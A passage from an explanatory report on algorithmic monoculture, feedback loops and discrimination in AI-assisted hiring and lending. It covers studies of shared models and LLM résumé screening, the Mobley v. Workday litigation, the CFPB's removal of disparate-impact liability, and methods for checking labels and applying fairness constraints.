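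They also ran 939 of the applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and the least successful person passed 52. When the simulation limited people to models linked to their real applications through shared applicants, each person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. The average person had actually submitted 1.24.

The evidence on lending is much thinner. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) includes lending among the fields where shared algorithms are increasingly common, and notes that few decision-makers can afford to build their own. No comparable study seems to have followed loan applicants from lender to lender. The subprime crisis showed that a whole industry can rely on the same few inputs, but Rajan and colleagues measured errors in predicting default, not how often the same people were refused.

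### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can hurt the employers too, even if it is more accurate than their own recruiters. In an invented example, two employers each want to hire one person from a pool with one outstanding candidate. Each employer's recruiter has a 50% chance of ranking that candidate first, and otherwise ranks them too low to be hired. A vendor's algorithm has a 70% chance of ranking them first. The employers choose in random order, and the recruiters and the algorithm make independent mistakes. The table gives one employer's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

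| This employer uses | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| The algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

An employer does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 35% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, down from 37.5% when they used their own recruiters. With two recruiters, one of the employers hires that candidate 75% of the time, because the second recruiter may notice someone the first overlooked. With the shared algorithm, this falls to 70%.

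Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a trap exists under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in each must be better, on average, than the runner-up in the same ranking. Second, an employer that chooses second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, for any level of recruiter accuracy, there is some more accurate algorithm that both employers would adopt even though it would leave them worse off overall. A much more accurate algorithm avoids the trap. In the example, one that was right 80% of the time would beat the two recruiters.

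The conditions hold for three candidates if errors follow a bell curve, but fail for some other kinds of error. The losses in the paper's numerical examples are also small. In one, the average quality of hires is about 4% lower than with human evaluators, and in another, with three employers, it falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that shared algorithms do not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. "Welfare" in Kleinberg and Raghavan's title means the quality of the people hired, so their theorem does not measure harm to applicants.

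Raghavan has since argued that the dangers to applicants are also smaller than critics suppose. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if 90 employers each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people are left without a job whether or not the employers share a ranking. An employer whose first choice has been hired elsewhere moves down the list. The calculation with ten employers instead assumed a fixed cut-off, which lets the number of people hired vary.

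This is a good reason not to expect shared models to raise unemployment. It applies less to lending, where the number of loans is not fixed in the same way. A bank can lend to everyone above its cut-off. If all banks use one model with a cut-off of 0.9, and it wrongly scores a reliable borrower at 0.89, they will all reject that person, and no vacancy will open later as one might in hiring. Even in hiring, a shared mistake can decide who goes without a job.

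### Language models that make the same mistakes

Employers can buy models from different companies and still reject the same people. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared LLMs' wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

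The team then had 20 LLMs rate 60 real résumés for 30 real job descriptions, and simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used a varied mix of LLMs, about 20% got none. If they all used one LLM for the same job, 75% would get none. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate.

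Sharing a model looked better in a second simulation, in which each employer had one job to fill. Applicants who found work got employers they liked better when all employers used the same LLM, because anyone who received one offer tended to receive several. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random, so people with time to apply widely had less of an advantage. Employers made the best hires when they used the latest models, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of a random mix of models.

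In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked whether post-training makes models more alike. They tested ten open models from ten developers, each in a base version (pre-trained only) and a post-trained version. For each of 76 occupations, they built ten test cases, each with a job vacancy and two short candidate profiles. The synthetic candidates had job titles, degrees and skills drawn from patterns in real vacancies and online profiles. The model had to choose one candidate to interview.

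Bone and colleagues then created eight versions of each case by changing one candidate's name to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and the graduation year to suggest an age under 35 or over 45. Every model judged each version 20 times, with the altered candidate listed first in half of the trials. The researchers counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time.

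| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates systemically excluded | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Range across the eight demographic groups | 2.9–8.3% | 12.2–21.7% |
| Variation in choices explained by qualifications | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| Variation in choices explained by race, sex and age | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Most of the rise in exclusion came from better selection, where "better" means only that the wording of the chosen profile matched the vacancy more closely. Post-trained models gave more weight to how well a candidate's job title, degree and skills fitted the vacancy, so they picked the same candidate more often. Because one candidate in each pair has to lose, ten models that always picked the better match would exclude about half of the altered candidates, so the increase from 5.6% to 17.3% does not measure harm.

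The differences between groups are more worrying, because all eight versions of a candidate had the same qualifications. Age accounted for most of these differences. Post-training lowered the callback rate for older candidates by a further 3.6 percentage points relative to younger ones, and eight of the ten models shifted against older candidates. On average, the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. In Olmo, the only model whose intermediate versions the team could test, the age penalty grew from 5 to 10 points during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model on examples of good answers. Selection on qualifications also improved most during this stage.

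This comparison comes closer than Gao and colleagues' audit to testing whether post-training changes bias, and it gives their explanation only limited support. Post-training moved the models towards Black candidates by 1.5 points on average, but two models accounted for nearly all of that shift.

The exclusion rates depend heavily on what the models are asked to do. When Bone and colleagues asked them to score one candidate at a time from 1 to 10, the exclusion rates for different groups ranged from 47% to 55% after post-training, compared with less than 1% before it. Older candidates again did worse. The models were also small enough to run on a single graphics chip, and the profiles were much shorter than real résumés. The study is therefore better evidence that separately developed models can acquire the same bias than it is of how many people employers will exclude.

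### Decisions that shape the next model's data

A widely used system can also affect the records that developers use to train its successor. A lender that learns whether people repay only by lending to them can keep making the same mistake. Suppose it requires an estimated 90% chance of repayment and doesn't know that 92% of people in each of two groups, A and B, would repay.

1. In the first year it makes 1,000 loans to A and 50 to B. In A, 920 people repay. In B, six people default instead of the expected four, so 44 repay.
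2. A model trained on these records scores A at 0.92 and B at 0.88.
3. The lender accepts applicants from A and refuses those from B.
4. The next year's records contain new loans to A but none to B, so the evidence on B is still 44 out of 50.
5. The retrained model scores B at 0.88 again, and the lender refuses B for another year.

This can happen through ordinary bad luck, since 50 such borrowers will produce six or more defaults about 21% of the time. If the lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 9 on a default, it expects to lose 20 on a hundred loans to B, when it would actually earn 20. The loop preserves this undue pessimism, but it would correct undue optimism. If 48 of the 50 had repaid, the lender would have kept lending to B, and new records would have pulled the score down from 0.96 towards 0.92.

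The error grows if the lender fills the gap by counting refused applicants as defaulters. With 50 applicants from B each year, the score falls from 0.88 to 0.44 and then to 0.29, although nobody in B has become less reliable.

If twenty lenders each started with their own 50 loans to B, about four would stop lending to B after the first year, while the others would continue lending and collecting evidence. If all twenty relied on one model trained on a single set of 50 loans, there would be a 21% chance that none of them lent to B, and then no lender would collect the records that could reveal the mistake. Pooling data from all twenty would give the model 1,000 loans to B and reduce the chance of such an unlucky result to roughly 1%.

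Hedden and Raghavan consider this loss of experimentation perhaps the most compelling objection to shared algorithms. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options of unknown quality, where each person picked the option with the better record so far. People who all saw the same records identified the better option less reliably than people divided into separate groups. A lender could escape the loop by randomly approving some applicants its model would refuse. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) shows that randomised rules of this kind can learn the best policy from their own results, whereas fixed cut-offs may not.

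In policing, a similar loop can run away instead of getting stuck. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) represent crimes recorded in two areas as red and black balls in a bag, with one colour for each area. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends a police officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the bag. If officers find a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols. Reports from residents weaken the effect but do not remove it.

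Ensign and colleagues name hiring and lending as similar problems, but the comparison depends on what the system records. Their policing model adds up crimes, so an area looks worse just because officers patrol it more. A lender that calculates the share of borrowers who repay does not have that problem. An employer that trains a model to score applicants by their resemblance to current staff might, because each round of hiring adds more people of the kind the model already scores highly. These results come from mathematics and simulation and do not show how often such loops occur at real banks or employers.

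Predictions can also change the outcomes they predict, which researchers call performative prediction. One example in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) is the effect, mentioned earlier, of a bank's interest rate on its borrowers. *Performative Prediction* (2020) examines when repeated retraining settles on a stable model, one that already fits the data its own use produces. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), retraining reaches a single stable model if the data respond weakly and smoothly enough to changes in the model.

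A cut-off can prevent this, because a tiny change in a score may reverse a decision. Suppose 12% of a group of borrowers would default on a large loan and 8% on a small one, and the bank gives large loans to anyone whose predicted risk is below 10%. If the model predicts 8%, they get large loans and 12% default. If the developers then retrain it on those results and it predicts 12%, they get small loans and 8% default. No prediction matches the default rate once the bank acts on it. Stability does not guarantee a good result either. Retraining never changes the model that refuses group B, but that model costs the lender money and denies reliable borrowers credit.

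### Inspecting and correcting one system

The same concentration that spreads a mistake can make it easier to find and fix. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to detect when hiring outcomes depend on one ranking than when they result from many algorithms and the order in which employers hire. The health-care algorithm supports their argument, since one manufacturer could correct the label for every hospital using the software. Making a similar correction at the 108 companies that Kline and colleagues audited would mean changing recruiters' habits at each one.

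Software also allows tests that would be impossible with people. Bommasani and colleagues could find out how 939 applicants would have fared with 495 models, but hundreds of recruiters could not assess the same applicants without fatigue or memory affecting their answers.

A shared system can combine several assessments. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, employers made the best hires when they all used the average of many independent scores. They did slightly worse when each used its own score, and worse still when they all relied on the same single score. However, someone has to pay for the separate assessments, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is always practical. Like pooling managers' decisions, averaging would also leave shared biases in place, such as the age penalty in the models that Bone and colleagues tested.

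Auditors can miss disparities in individual positions if they only look at pooled results. Across all positions, pymetrics models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators usually become concerned when a group's rate is below 0.8 of the highest group's. Researchers at pymetrics had pooled the data this way and found no difference that would prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found that, in 10.6% of those with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates.

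Outside researchers also need access to vendors' data. Bommasani and colleagues could do this work because pymetrics gave them its data and agreed not to edit or veto the results. They worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from doing the same, and recommend that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

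## Responsibility when nobody intended the harm

American law gives a rejected applicant two main ways to allege discrimination. In a disparate treatment claim, the applicant has to show that a company treated them worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. In a disparate impact claim, the applicant challenges a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, and does not have to prove that anyone intended the harm.

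If the company in the promotion example kept the group column in its model, a candidate from group B could allege disparate treatment, because the model would score equally good people differently by group. If the developers deleted the column but kept an input that revealed the group, the candidate would usually have to claim disparate impact instead. If the developers chose that input to keep out group B, it would still be disparate treatment, but the candidate would have to prove that this was their reason.

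### The steps of an impact claim

The US Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about bad proxies for job performance. The company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements ruled out far more Black than white candidates. Nobody had shown that either requirement predicted good work, and employees who met neither were already doing the same jobs well.

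Under Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, an impact claim now has three steps:

1. The applicant identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes disproportionate harm to a protected group.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with "business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs with less harm.

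The second step tests whether the proxy is valid. Employers can defend against age claims more easily, because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

The promotion example shows how a biased label can survive all three steps. In one version, the developers replaced the group column with an input that identifies the group correctly 90% of the time. The model passes 36% of people in A and 4% of those in B, so the first step is easy. At the second, the company could correctly argue that the score is related to the job, since everyone who passes is good at the job.

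The claim would then depend on the third step. A model without the revealing input would pass every good candidate, so the candidate's lawyers would offer it as the alternative. But the company could reply that the alternative matches its promotion records in only 84.0% of cases, compared with 84.8% for its current model. If the court accepted promotion as the measure of good work, the fairer model would look slightly less accurate.

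In lending, the equivalent second step is to test whether a practice predicts creditworthiness. Official commentary on the federal lending rules used to give the example of a minimum income for an overdraft. Such a rule might exclude more women and minority applicants, but it would probably be lawful if the lender could show that income was linked to creditworthiness. The lender described earlier, which approved 90% of group A and 60% of group B, would have a strong defence because it judged everyone's risk correctly.

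### The case for and against liability without intent

Proxy failures, such as the health-care algorithm's cost label, rarely involve intent to discriminate. If the law covered only intentional discrimination, patients or applicants harmed by a badly chosen label would have no claim, and companies would have less reason to check their labels.

Lenders cannot always see their mistakes, so a financial incentive to fix them may not be enough. Opponents say this incentive already gives companies a reason to check. In comments on a federal rule, an industry group argued that lenders have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers and to drop policies that get in the way. But a lender that stops lending to a group collects no new records that could correct its pessimism. The platform in the fintech audit earned more from women because it overestimated their risk, so it would not have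 noticed the error from its profits.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules on fair lending, once allowed for impact claims but now opposes them. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) gives two practical reasons. Lenders worried about liability may take race or sex into account when designing their policies, which the law is meant to prevent. They may also avoid new or cheaper methods because they cannot predict the effect on each group. The agency adds that impact liability may be unconstitutional for some protected groups, but it reaches no conclusion.

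The fintech audit gives some support to the first concern, because the correction that made predictions accurate for every group used race and sex. The second concern also applies to hiring. Software is easier to inspect than a recruiter's reasoning, so a company that fears statistical evidence might go back to its recruiters. Yet in both hiring field experiments, the models selected a more diverse group than the recruiters did.

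A gap in outcomes between groups is only the first step of a claim, and a company that has validated its proxy has a defence. The main weakness of impact liability for AI systems seems to be that courts may accept validation against a biased label, which abolishing this liability would not fix.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case on AI hiring tools is against a vendor, Workday, which sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company on 21 February 2023. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him. Once, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. His complaint alleges that the tools learned from biased data and incorporated pymetrics, the kind of game-based assessment that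 Bommasani and colleagues studied.

District Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. In April the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) filed a brief arguing that Workday could be liable under federal law, as the law firm Cooley notes in *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

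In her 12 July order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Lin allowed part of the amended complaint to proceed. She decided who could be liable if the software discriminated, but not whether it did, because a judge has to treat the plaintiff's factual allegations as true at this stage.

Federal job discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged this. She saw no legal difference between delegating the task to software and to a person. She rejected his other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it finds workers for employers.

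Lin used a hypothetical case to explain why the law needs to cover vendors. In it, a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and employers use the tool without knowing that it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer could succeed only if the employer knew. Lin reasoned that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor counted as an agent.

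Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate, but she let his disparate impact claims proceed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she found it plausible that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications, given the number and timing of his rejections and the alleged bias in the training data.

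Repeated rejections are better evidence of a common cause than of discrimination, because the cause could be either a biased model or a résumé that many employers had good reason to reject.

On 16 May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. It covers applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's AI tools allegedly scored, sorted, ranked or screened. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that such certification is preliminary. After the two sides exchange evidence, defendants typically ask the court to break up the collective, and the judge examines it more strictly. In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to applicants screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired,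 and left Workday's objections about different algorithms for that later stage.

Lin ruled on the scope of the case again on 22 June 2026, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law did not cover applicants outside the state seeking jobs elsewhere. Lin disagreed because Workday had allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. She also let a claim proceed that the software uses gaps in employment history and similar signs as stand-ins for disability. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, but claims for Black applicants, women and people over 40 continue. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

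The next dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), an account based on the two filings, gives the company's main arguments:

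- It has no evidence that its AI scored, ranked or screened the great majority of those who joined.
- Two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained none, and gave no opinion on causation.
- Applicants report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not.

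The last argument is weaker than it sounds. Employers everywhere reject most applications, so people who joined a lawsuit would tell much the same stories whether or not the software was biased. A useful comparison would need rejection rates for older and younger applicants, with and without each feature. The missing age data is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, though an expert might be able to estimate ages from graduation dates, as the fintech platform estimated race from names.

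Workday also says that recruiters make the decisions, so whether it acted as an employer's agent has to be judged job by job. Even if recruiters have formal control, the software could still influence their decisions. Participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues often followed biased advice. Bommasani and colleagues found disparities in individual positions that pooled figures had hidden. Analysing each job separately could therefore strengthen one applicant's case, but it could also support Workday's argument that thousands of applicants do not belong in a single lawsuit.

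Sellers cites court filings that put the number of applications rejected using Workday's software at 1.1 billion, but that figure can overstate the size of the case because it covers the company's software in general. Workday's November filings do not give the number of people its AI features rejected. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

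### The federal retreat in lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex and age. Regulation B, which implements the Act, had recognised disparate-impact claims since 1977 under an "effects test". In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. A year later the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B and added a statement that ECOA does not recognise it. The agency adopted the proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The law firm Husch Blackwell gives the effective date as 21 July 2026.

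The Supreme Court has accepted impact claims under the laws on employment, age discrimination and housing, relying on phrases in those laws that refer to the effects of an action. The CFPB argues that ECOA has no such phrase, since it only forbids a lender to discriminate "on the basis of" a listed trait. Opponents reply that ECOA does contain language about effects, and that the Court has not required any particular wording. They also cite a 1976 Senate report, which stated that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB accepts that this legislative history favours impact claims but gives the text more weight.

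The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact, and courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's reading. The rule may protect lenders in the meantime, because ECOA shields companies that follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down.

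The change matters most for personal loans, student loans and credit cards. Home loans are also covered by the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. For other loans, a borrower disadvantaged by a model that uses a stand-in for race may now have no federal claim without evidence of intent to discriminate.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second on 29 October 2026 in the federal court in Massachusetts. According to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them, the plaintiffs also object to two other changes. One narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and the other restricts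 lending programmes designed for disadvantaged groups.

Borrowers can expect little help from other federal agencies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, has also stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims, as Berry reported in August 2026 in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

### States and the European Union

Some states have taken a more active role. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The office alleged that Earnest's model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. It also alleged that the company automatically refused some people because of their immigration status. A college's default rate may well both help predict repayment and act as a stand-in for race. Had the case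 gone to trial, the outcome would therefore probably have depended on the second and third steps of an impact claim.

Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for protected traits. In Connecticut, employers have been unable since 1 October 2026 to use their reliance on an automated tool as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence that an employer tested the tool for bias, but testing does not guarantee protection. This provision does not create a new kind of claim, so an applicant still has to prove discrimination. It is close to Lin's reasoning that handing a task to software makes no legal difference.

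The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems without requiring anyone to show harm first. Most AI systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates or assess people's creditworthiness count as "high-risk", though those that detect financial fraud are exempt. Providers must manage risks, check their training data for possible biases and design the system so that people can oversee it. Lenders that use such systems must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

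## Repairs and what they cost

A law that requires a company to look for bias does not specify how to fix it, and the right repair depends on the cause. For example, choosing a better label won't help a lender that has no repayment records for one group. If an employer's managers rate people unfairly, collecting more ratings won't help either, because the new ratings would be unfair too.

### Choosing and checking a label

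A company with a bad label can train its model on a different one, as the manufacturer of the health-care algorithm did, but it is hard to know whether the new label is better. According to Guerdan and colleagues, developers first choose which recorded data will stand for the goal, and then train a model to predict it. Developers can use held-out cases to check the model's predictions, but not their choice of data, because those cases don't contain the true outcome either.

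The check that takes the least effort is a thought experiment called the "Oracle Test". Developers imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still worry them. If the label is promotion, a perfect model would still pass over good people in group B, so the concern is with the label itself. The test needs no data, but it cannot measure how large the problem is.

Another check is to train a model on one outcome and see whether its scores also predict other outcomes that experts think are related to the goal. An employer could train on promotions and compare the scores with sales or retention. But the second outcome has to be measured independently of the first. If the managers who decided promotions also wrote the performance reviews, the two will agree even where both are wrong.

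An independent check can be small. Suppose the company in the promotion example gives an accurate work test to 125 randomly chosen employees from each group, and about 50 in each group turn out to be good. When the company checks its records, it should find that managers promoted about 75% of the good employees in A and 45% in B. The standard error of that gap is about 9 percentage points, so a 30-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance. Real work tests are less accurate, and some disadvantage the same group that the managers do.

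Where no such test exists, Guerdan and colleagues suggest a sensitivity analysis to find how wrong the label could be before a conclusion fails. Managers promoted 180 people in B. If they promoted a share r of the good employees and nobody else, B had 180/r good employees. They passed over 60 good employees if r was 75%, 120 if it was 60%, and 220 if it was 45%. The company cannot tell from its file which figure is right, but it can decide whether it would still use the model in the worst case.

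All these checks depend on the company knowing what it wants. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that organisations can state their goals in advance. He draws on a 1959 paper by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that administrators find out what they value by choosing between actual policies. That seems right, and it suggests training a model on each plausible label and comparing who gets selected before settling on one. Obermeyer and colleagues did this with three health-care labels and found a difference that nobody could have seen from the labels' names.

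### Accepting uncertain applicants to learn about them

When outcomes are missing, an organisation can collect them only by accepting some people it would otherwise reject. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested a systematic way to do this on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and the company hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

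The team compared the recruiters with two models. The standard model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty, so it ranked people by an optimistic estimate of their chances. If one applicant has a predicted chance of 12%, give or take 2 points, and another has 9%, give or take 6, the standard model ranks the first higher. The exploring model compares 14% with 15% and ranks the second higher, because interviewing that applicant would provide more information. Both models updated as results came in and chose as many people as the recruiters had.

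| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

The hiring rates for the models are estimates because many of the people they selected were never interviewed. Li and colleagues inferred those outcomes from interviewed applicants with similar files. This works only if recruiters did not act on information missing from the data, which seems plausible because they had never met the applicants. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and strict recruiters' picks did no better in interviews than lenient recruiters' picks, which suggests that recruiters were not spotting strengths the data missed.

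A bigger weakness is that "quality" here means being hired by this company. If its interviewers were biased, the exploring model would learn their bias more efficiently. In a small group of employees, the models' scores were more closely associated with good performance ratings and promotions than scores from a model of the recruiters' choices were. But Li and colleagues call this evidence noisy, and ratings and promotions also reflect people's opinions. The study was also a simulation, in which the models could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had interviewed.

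Exploration leaves the company with about five fewer hires per hundred interviews than the standard model, and its staff spend time on interviews that don't end in a hire. It also takes interview places from some applicants. Under the exploring model, the white share of interviewees stayed about the same as under the recruiters, while the Asian share fell from 57% to 43%. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the model, it still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did, but the Asian share rose and the white share fell. An employer that adopts this method is therefore also deciding which groups get fewer interviews, even if it sets no quota.

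An unsuccessful loan can do an applicant much more harm than an unsuccessful interview, which takes up an afternoon. The lender that needs 90% of borrowers to repay, for example, wrongly believes that only 88% of group B would. If the true rate were 92%, the lender would need about 740 loans to measure it with a standard error of one percentage point. It would make money on them, although 59 borrowers would default. If the 88% estimate were right after all, 89 would default, and the lender would lose 148 times its profit on a single repaid loan. The knowledge would benefit the lender and later applicants, while the people who defaulted would be left with the debt and a damaged credit record. Smaller test loans would limit the harm, but people may repay a small loan more reliably than the larger one the lender wants to learn about.

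### Imposing a fairness constraint

Developers can also leave the label alone and require the model's decisions to satisfy a statistical rule. Three rules dominate the discussion:

- Equal selection rates, or "demographic parity": the system accepts the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates, or "equalized odds": it accepts the same share of each group's good applicants, and the same share of each group's bad ones.
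- Calibration: among people with a given score, the same share turn out to be good in each group, and that share matches the score.

These rules conflict when the groups have different base rates, or shares of good applicants. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a loan, and a calibrated model gives everyone a repayment score of 0.8 or 0.2. In group A, 50 people get the high score and 50 the low one, so 50 would repay (40 + 10). In group B, 25 get the high score and 75 the low one, so 35 would repay (20 + 15). The table shows three ways of using these scores, with group A's figure first.

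| Rule | Accepted | Good applicants accepted | Bad applicants accepted | Accepted people who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every high score | 50%, 25% | 80%, 57% | 20%, 8% | 80%, 80% |
| Equal selection rates | 50%, 50% | 80%, 71% | 20%, 38% | 80%, 50% |
| Equal error rates | 38%, 31% | 61%, 61% | 15%, 15% | 80%, 68% |

The first rule treats applicants with equal scores equally, but it turns away more of B's good applicants. The second accepts 25 people from B with low scores, 20 of whom will default. The third uses a lottery to reject about 12 of A's 50 high scorers and accept about 6 of B's 75 low scorers. Under the second and third rules, approved applicants from the two groups are no longer equally likely to repay.

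A cleverer algorithm would not escape this. Let p be a group's base rate, t the share of its good applicants whom the lender accepts, and f the share of its bad ones. The lender accepts pt + (1 − p)f of the group, and the share of accepted people who repay is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If t and f are the same in both groups but p differs, selection rates can match only when t equals f, which means the decisions carry no information about who will repay. Repayment rates among those accepted can match only if f is zero, which means the lender never accepts an applicant who won't repay.

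Someone therefore has to choose a rule, and Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) argue in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* that any choice involves a claim about what people deserve. They also argue that a fairness metric is itself a proxy, because it reduces a complicated moral idea to a simple formula, and so is especially exposed to Goodhart's law once developers optimise it. A loan, for instance, helps someone who can repay it and harms someone who cannot. Equal selection rates count both loans as benefits, so in the example the second rule looks like a gain for B although most of the extra borrowers default.

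Optimisation can also satisfy a metric by making some people worse off and nobody better off, which philosophers call levelling down. If a model is less accurate for one group, changing the cut-offs can equalise accuracy only by adding random errors for the other group. Weerts and colleagues think this might be defensible in hiring, where a place lost by one group goes to another, but not in medicine, where misdiagnosing more people in one group does not help the other.

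They argue that developers should state the moral and factual assumptions behind a fairness metric, check whether those assumptions hold, and explain their choice publicly, rather than drop fairness metrics. For instance, if managers marked everyone in one group down by roughly the same amount, lowering that group's cut-off by that amount directly corrects the fault.

The promotion example shows how much depends on those assumptions. Both groups are equally good, so it would be reasonable to require equal selection rates, and a model that passes all 800 good people meets that requirement. But an auditor who treated the promotion record as the truth would find that this model passes 14% of the "bad" people in A and 27% of those in B, because managers had left more good employees unpromoted in B than in A. The auditor would then reject the model for having unequal error rates, even though it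 makes no mistakes.

Narayanan takes the stricter view that metrics are at best diagnostics and should never serve as constraints. That fits cases where nobody knows why the groups differ. It seems too strict where a company has measured the bias in its label, since a group-specific cut-off then corrects a known error. Because this correction treats people differently by group, the obstacle is legal, as it is for adding race and gender to credit models.

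### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The third step of a disparate impact claim depends on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, and a company can look for one before anybody sues. Its developers can train many models with different inputs, settings or labels, keep those that are about as accurate as the best, and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups.

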